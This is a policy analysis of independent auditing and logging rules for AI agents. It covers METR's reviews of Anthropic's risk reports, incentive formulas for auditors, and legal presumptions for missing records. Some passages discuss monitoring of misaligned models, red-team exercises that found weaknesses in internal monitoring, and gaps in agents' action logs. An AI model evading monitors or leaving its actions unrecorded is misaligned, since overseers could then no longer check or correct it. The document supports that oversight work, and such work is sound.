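METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes read an internal version of the company's August report. They tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July, mainly because the models had limited abilities. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

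Anyone who read only the public report would therefore have had too favourable a view of the monitoring. There may have been good reasons to withhold the examples, but someone outside the company had to read them before the public could learn whether they made the monitoring look better or worse.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on the internal report, so they were checking Anthropic's description of its monitoring, much as NHTSA had to rely on Cruise's description of a crash. METR has tested such systems directly on other occasions. Its *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers probed the companies' internal monitoring and found new weaknesses both times.

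### When a false report pays

The two pollution studies suggest a simple way to think about an auditor's incentives. Let:

- r be the value of the future audits that a favourable report would secure
- s be the value of any other business or payments it would bring
- c be the cost of the work that the auditor could skip
- d be the chance that someone discovers a false report
- L be what the auditor would then lose

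A false report pays when:

r + s + c > dL

Suppose r is €50,000, s is €30,000, c is €10,000 and L is €200,000. The chance of discovery, d, must be at least 45% to make honesty the better choice. If someone other than the audited company assigns the auditor, r falls to zero and d only needs to be 20%. If the auditor also can't do other business with the company, 5% is enough. These numbers are invented, but they show why Gujarat's package worked better than China's. Gujarat's rules reduced r, and re-measurement increased d. China's reform similarly reduced r but didn't change s.

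Five conditions for independence follow from this:

| Question | Condition |
|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | Someone other than the operator, who can't dismiss the auditor either |
| Who pays? | A fund or regulator, at a rate that covers the work and doesn't depend on the findings. The auditor sells nothing else to the operator |
| Who may refuse access? | Not the operator, or at least not without a penalty |
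| Who checks the auditor? | A third party that repeats a random share of the work |
| Who may publish? | The auditor, without the operator's approval |

Re-checks can be effective even when they cover a small share of an auditor's reports. If an auditor files false reports on ten plants and a third party re-checks each plant with an independent probability of 20%, there is an 89% chance that it re-checks at least one. Agent logs may be easier to re-check than pollution, because an email's delivery record doesn't change from week to week as emissions can, provided someone keeps it.

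Access and publication matter because even an honest auditor can't report on records they can't see, and a report that only the operator reads can't lead to a penalty. Before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator thought the audits so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

Legal separation guarantees little independence, so it isn't on the list. The trustee that vouched for Wirecard's missing money was a separate company, and so were China's monitoring firms.

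The same conditions apply to outside recorders, except that competition is more likely to make them keep fewer records than to make them falsify records. A mail service or model provider with thousands of customers has little reason to falsify one law firm's log, but customers can leave a provider that keeps more than they like. A legal minimum for every provider would remove that pressure, since customers couldn't avoid the minimum by switching.

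### METR's terms with AI companies

METR publishes the terms of its work in unusual detail, so readers can check them against these conditions. The terms varied considerably during 2026.

| Work | What METR could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Each company's most capable internal models and a range of non-public information | Withdraw silently, or redact its own non-public information, but not veto the public report |
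| Review of Anthropic's risk report, published 20 October | The internal version of the report | Veto publication or redact any part, though it did neither |
| Assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, published 5 November | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| Investigation of the four cybersecurity incidents | Transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and staff | Decline to extend the work beyond the initial eight weeks |

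METR depends less on AI companies for money than other outside auditors do. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it access to models, which it also uses for its own research. METR is funded by donations, so it doesn't rely on a fee from any single company, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

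Even so, r isn't zero for an evaluator that takes no money, because it needs the company to grant it access again. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this influenced its decision to let them withdraw silently and its reluctance to contest redactions. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions.

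Four companies completed the pilot, but because participants could withdraw silently, readers also can't tell whether a fifth joined and dropped out when the findings looked bad.

AI companies still choose their outside evaluators and decide how much access to give them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six members, Anthropic provides their computers and workspace, and the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis. The team has much better access than the October review had, but Anthropic, rather than a regulator, chose METR.

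Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the arrangement can't work because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is weak on this point because a bank can't end its supervision by cancelling an agreement. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The formula above doesn't account for friendships, and rules about payment can't remove them.

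These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they don't show that its findings are biased. Some of its findings were unwelcome to Anthropic, and an evaluator that wanted only to please the company would have left them out. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

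Re-checking is the hardest condition to meet. METR has a policy of limiting conflicts of interest and disclosing any that remain, but this relies on METR to report on itself. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, had to expect that a college would repeat their measurements. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and either could re-check METR's work if it had access to the same evidence and a mandate to repeat some of that work.

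Publication has improved, though operators can still withhold important evidence. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could describe the important redactions, so readers know where evidence is missing and that the conclusions depend on it, but they can't judge whether METR weighed that evidence correctly.

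Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this matters more in AI than the word "auditing" suggests. Financial auditors apply settled standards to structured claims, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Any verdict on that question therefore depends heavily on judgement, which outsiders can't challenge without seeing the evidence. Anthropic responds that some of the evidence could help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows that evidence to evaluators instead of publishing it.

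METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to weigh it. A second evaluator could read the same material without seeing METR's conclusions, and the two could then publish how much they agreed without revealing the evidence.

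## Penalties and presumptions for missing records

Even if an auditor can show that the law firm's log lacks an entry, the firm faces no consequences unless the law imposes them. Some laws allow a court to assume that the missing record would have hurt the party that should have kept it. One US environmental rule replaces missing data with an unfavourable number.

### Lost evidence in US federal courts

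Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) deals with electronic information that a party to a lawsuit has lost. Suppose the client whose bank details leaked sues the law firm in a federal court, and the email agent's log is gone. The judge would first have to establish three things:

1. The firm should have preserved the log because it was already in a lawsuit or should have expected one.
2. It lost the log because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it.
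3. Nobody can restore or replace the log, for instance with the mail service's copy.

If the loss harmed the client's case, the judge may then order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the client tell the jury about the missing log. The harshest sanctions require a finding that the firm intended to deprive the client of the log. With that finding, the judge may presume that the log was unfavourable to the firm, instruct the jury to presume so, or decide the case against the firm.

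The intent requirement dates from December 2015. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal Judicature, reports that several federal appeals courts had previously accepted that negligence could be enough for a court to assume lost evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. The committee that drafted the new rule reasoned that carelessly lost information could have helped either side. *Amended Rule 37(e)* explains that judges can't avoid the requirement by relying on their general powers or on state law. But the rule covers only electronic information, so in some courts a firm that carelessly shredded a paper log could face a harsher sanction than one that carelessly deleted an electronic log.

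Grimm (2015) points out that the rule creates no duty to preserve anything and relies on the one courts had already developed. That duty may begin later than a victim would expect. In *Chepilko v. Henry*, a man accused a New York police lieutenant of using excessive force. The National Law Review reports that a civilian complaint and a public records request did not require the police to preserve camera footage that may have shown the incident. Similarly, the outside lawyer's complaint might not require the law firm to stop deleting records on its usual schedule.

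### Records that nobody made

Rule 37(e) probably doesn't apply to a record that never existed. The Boston Bar Association's *The Impact of Recent Revisions to Fed. R. Civ. P. 37(e)* notes that courts can act under the rule only when a party has lost information that it should have preserved. The law firm can't lose an entry that its harness never wrote. An operator that deletes a damaging log after a complaint therefore risks losing its case, but one that never logged blocked emails is unlikely to be penalized under the rule.

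A victim could argue that the information did exist, if only for a moment. In 2007, under an earlier version of the rules, a federal court in California ordered the file-sharing search site TorrentSpy to keep data that passed through its servers' memory but that it didn't log. The court didn't punish the site for having failed to keep the data before. The National Police Accountability Project (2022) made a related argument in a brief to a Louisiana court, saying that an officer who doesn't activate a body camera destroys existing evidence because of how the cameras work. (Many body cameras constantly overwrite a short buffer of video until someone presses record.)

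A harness also holds each tool call in memory before running or rejecting it, so the argument could apply to agents. But the duty to preserve begins only when the operator should expect a lawsuit, so it would rarely cover the email that started the dispute.

Colorado law deals more directly with police officers who fail to record. *Missing Police Body Camera Videos* describes one such failure in Chicago, where the officer who fatally shot Paul O'Neal pressed record only after firing. The Colorado statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-31-902*, lists the situations in which an officer must have a camera on. If the officer fails to activate it, an investigator or court may infer that the missing footage would have shown misconduct, except in a criminal case against the officer. This inference doesn't require proof that footage ever existed or that the officer meant to hide anything.

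Intent still affects the punishment. An officer who leaves a camera off to conceal wrongdoing is suspended from police work for at least a year, or permanently if someone died or was seriously injured.

The statute also presumes that a prosecutor can't use statements that the officer should have recorded but didn't. In the Colorado Supreme Court case *People v. Havens* (2025), an officer had muted his camera while colleagues chatted and forgot to unmute it when a motel clerk told him a suspect's room number. The trial judge refused to hear the officer's explanation and excluded the drugs police found in the room. The Supreme Court reversed because the prosecution should have had a chance to rebut the presumption, and it left the outcome to a new hearing.

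A law on AI agents could work the same way. It would list which actions operators must record, let a court draw an unfavourable conclusion if a record is missing, and give the operator a chance to explain.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised product liability law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

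- If the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate.
- If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.
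- If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumption for failing to disclose probably wouldn't apply to an operator or provider that never made a log, because it has no log at its disposal. The explanatory recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) state that a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling existing evidence. That could mean producing a readable timeline from scattered logs, but compiling can't recover an event that nobody recorded.

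The presumption about safety requirements is more promising. According to the recitals, it covers products that lack legally required means of logging their operation. For AI, this depends largely on the EU AI Act's logging duties, which start in December 2027 at the earliest. The presumption also concerns what a product can record, so an agent that can log its emails may meet the requirement even if the operator has switched logging off.

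The directive doesn't cover the law firm's leak, because it provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally, but not for a breach of privacy alone. It also applies mainly to manufacturers and suppliers. A firm that develops an agent for its own use counts as a manufacturer, but one that buys an agent usually doesn't. The client would have to rely on data protection law or national liability rules instead.

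### The proposal that the EU withdrew

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered more operators. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people who claimed that someone's negligent use or supply of AI had harmed them. A court could have ordered the provider or operator of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and presumed that a provider or operator who refused had breached their duty of care. In some cases, the court could also have presumed that a proven fault had caused the AI system's harmful output.

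The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* describes the EU as choosing to adapt existing law to AI. This leaves negligence claims against operators mostly to national law. Even the withdrawn proposal would have done little about records nobody made, because it too covered only evidence at the defendant's disposal.

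*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), an earlier report by the Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, recommended that if logged information is absent, a court should presume whatever that information was needed to prove. In the report's example, two automated cars collide at a point where they should have agreed which would go first. If one owner withholds her car's data, the court presumes that her car told the other to go first and then went anyway.

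If the owner had no data because the car couldn't log it, she would still have to pay but could recover the money from the manufacturer. The experts wanted a logging duty only where it was proportionate. They would have excluded a talking doll, because recording a child's conversations would do more harm than good.

| Rule | Does it cover a record nobody made? | Main consequence | Does this require intent? |
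|---|---|---|---|
| US Rule 37(e) | Probably not | Court may presume the lost information was unfavourable | Yes |
| Colorado's camera law | Yes | Court or investigator may infer misconduct | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Only if the product lacks a legally required logging function | Court presumes a defect | No |
| EU experts' 2019 proposal | Yes | Court presumes what the record was needed to prove | No |

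### Replacing missing emissions data

US power plants follow a more mechanical rule. Many must measure the sulphur dioxide (SO2) in their chimneys every hour, and under the Acid Rain Program they must hold an allowance for each ton they emit. When a monitor fails, the plant must fill in the missing hours with a substitute value. The value depends on how long the outage lasts and on the monitor's availability, which is the share of operating hours with valid data.

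eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* sets out these tiers for SO2:

| Availability | Short outage | Longer outage |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | Over 24 hours: 90th percentile of recent readings, or that average if it is higher |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours: the same average | Over 8 hours: 95th percentile of recent readings, or that average if it is higher |
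| 80% to under 90% | Highest recent reading | Highest recent reading |
| Under 80% | Maximum potential concentration | Maximum potential concentration |

Recent readings are those from the last 720 hours of valid data. The 95th percentile is the level that only 5% of them exceed.

Suppose a plant's SO2 monitor is down for 12 hours. It read 300 parts per million (ppm) just before the outage and 340 ppm just after, an average of 320 ppm. The 95th percentile of recent readings is 480 ppm. The flow of gas is constant, and the plant emits one ton of SO2 an hour at 320 ppm.

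If the monitor has been available 96% of the time, a 12-hour outage counts as short, and the plant reports 320 ppm, or 12 tons. At 92% availability, the outage exceeds the eight-hour limit, so the plant reports 480 ppm, or 12 × 480/320 = 18 tons. The plant needs six more allowances for the same outage because its monitor has been less reliable. If the highest recent reading were 640 ppm and the maximum potential concentration were 1,600 ppm, the plant would report 24 tons at 85% availability and 60 tons at 75%.

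The regulator doesn't have to show why the monitor failed. The plant also recalculates the monitor's availability for each missing hour, according to FindLaw's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*, so every extra hour of downtime brings the plant closer to the next tier. J. J. Keller's *Initial missing data procedures* shows that if a new monitor has no earlier valid data, the plant starts with the maximum potential concentration.

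If a plant can show that its SO2 controls were working properly during the outage, it may use a lower value in the two harshest tiers.

The mildest tier can be abused. A plant that runs all year could lose up to 438 hours of data (5% of 8,760) and still have 95% availability. If it switched off the monitor for a few hours whenever emissions spiked, it could report the lower readings from before and after each spike. The incentive to keep good data is also weaker when allowances are cheap, because overstating emissions then costs the plant little.

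### A substitute value for an agent's log

A similar rule could work for the law firm's emails if an outside mail service supplied the total. Suppose the service shows that the agent sent 1,000 emails in a month. Among emails with complete records, 2% usually lack approval, and in the firm's worst month 10% did. A regulator could count violations among the missing records as follows, using invented tiers:

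| Emails with complete records | Missing records | Assumed share without approval | Violations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 50 | 2%, the usual rate | 1 |
| 900 | 100 | 10%, the worst month | 10 |
| 750 | 250 | 100% | 250 |

The regulator could use the total to set a fee or decide how often to inspect the firm. It shouldn't treat the total as a finding about any particular email, and the firm shouldn't discipline an employee because of a substitute value.

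This works because the number of emails is known and the worst answer for each is "not approved". Most agent actions have no such limit on how bad they could be. A plant's fuel and equipment limit how much SO2 it can emit in an hour, but an hour missing from an agent's logs could contain nothing or the transfer of every client file to a stranger. Past logs are also a poor basis for estimating the worst case, since the most serious event may never have happened before.

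A regulator could use limits enforced by someone outside the firm to work out the most an agent could have done while records were missing. If a bank lets an agent spend no more than €5,000 a day, the regulator could count each day without payment records as €5,000 of unexplained spending. The firm would then have a reason to give its agent a lower limit. For file access, the regulator could count the files the agent had permission to open, but that number wouldn't show how much harm the agent could do with them.

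### Reduced penalties for self-reporting

Economists Kaplow and Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) how a regulator can encourage people to report their own violations. Suppose a violator has a 10% chance of being caught and fined €2 million, which is an expected fine of €200,000. The violator will report if the fine for a self-reported violation is slightly below €200,000. Deterrence barely changes, because the violation costs about the same either way, and the regulator no longer has to investigate those who report.

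This could also make keeping logs less risky. In the earlier example of when omission pays, logging cost €20,000, the chance of a violation was 5%, and a regulator that found half of all gaps had to set the penalty for a gap at €220,000 to make omission unattractive. The penalty had to be that high because logs exposed the operator to the full €2 million fine.

If a self-reported violation cost €200,000, an operator with logs would expect to pay 0.05 × €200,000 = €10,000 in fines. An operator without logs would expect to pay the same amount (0.05 × 0.1 × €2,000,000). Not keeping logs would then save only the €20,000 logging cost, and a gap penalty of €40,000 would cancel that saving.

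The drawback is that an operator with logs would pay a tenth as much for each violation, so it would have less reason to prevent violations. A smaller discount would preserve more of the deterrent but require a larger gap penalty.

An operator that reports a gap in its records should get a large penalty discount only if it didn't choose to create the gap. In the original example, an operator gains €110,000 by omitting records. If it could report the gap and pay only €20,000, it would omit the records, report the gap and keep €90,000.

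### Random inspections

Random inspections encourage fuller records only if inspectors look for missing entries. If they just read the operator's log, a firm with detailed records is more likely to have its violations discovered than a firm with sparse ones. More inspections could then lead firms to log less. Inspectors should instead test for completeness as financial auditors do, by starting from an outside record, such as the mail service's list of deliveries, and checking that each item appears in the operator's log.

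Nobody can penalise a gap until a duty or an outside record reveals it. The SEC could fine brokers over messages on private phones because its rules required them to keep those messages. To penalise a missing entry for a blocked email, an inspector would need both a schema requiring the entry and another record showing the attempt, and a larger penalty wouldn't make up for the lack of either.

### Honest faults and small operators

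The main objection to these penalties is that they punish operators for accidents. SWE-agent dropped tool calls because of a design fault, so a firm using it could have an incomplete log without doing anything wrong. Small firms are also less able to find such faults or pay for better software. If the penalties were severe, some might stop using agents or move them to unapproved accounts.

Completeness thresholds can allow for ordinary failures, but they have to suit the operator's size. Suppose each email record has an independent 2% chance of going missing, and a firm faces a penalty if its log is less than 95% complete in any month. A firm that sends 2,000 emails a month would almost never be penalized. A firm that sends 20 would be penalized whenever two or more records went missing, which has about a 6% chance of happening in a given month and a 52% chance of happening at least once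 a year. Measuring completeness over the whole year would reduce the small firm's risk to about 0.1%.

An operator could choose which 5% of records to lose, so the allowance should exclude actions that could seriously harm someone, such as sending a client's file outside the firm. The operator should have to explain every missing record of such actions.

Colorado's law has a useful test for honest faults. The inference of misconduct doesn't apply if the camera malfunctioned and the officer either didn't know or couldn't fix it before the incident, provided police records show that the officer checked the camera at the start of the shift. An AI operator could similarly send a test email through its agent each morning and confirm that every expected entry reached the log. If logging failed later that day, the successful test would support the operator's claim that the failure was an honest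 fault.

Reporting gaps promptly would help too. If the law firm reports a lost hour of logs before anyone complains, it probably doesn't know which emails from that hour will matter, so its report is more credible than one made the day after a complaint. The reporting deadline should run from when the firm discovered the gap or should have discovered it. Otherwise, the firm could avoid the duty by never checking its logs.

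Sardianos and colleagues propose that operators declare in advance what they will record, which would protect firms whose software has known limits. A firm that had declared that its harness couldn't record rejected tool calls wouldn't be penalized for hiding them. But the declaration shouldn't excuse it from recording anything a minimum schema requires.

Whoever caused the gap should also bear some of the cost of compensating victims, as the EU experts proposed. A small law firm can't redesign the harness it uses, but the harness maker can fix the fault for every customer at once. The Product Liability Directive allows a manufacturer to agree not to recover such costs from a small software maker whose software it uses, but this doesn't limit what an injured person can claim.
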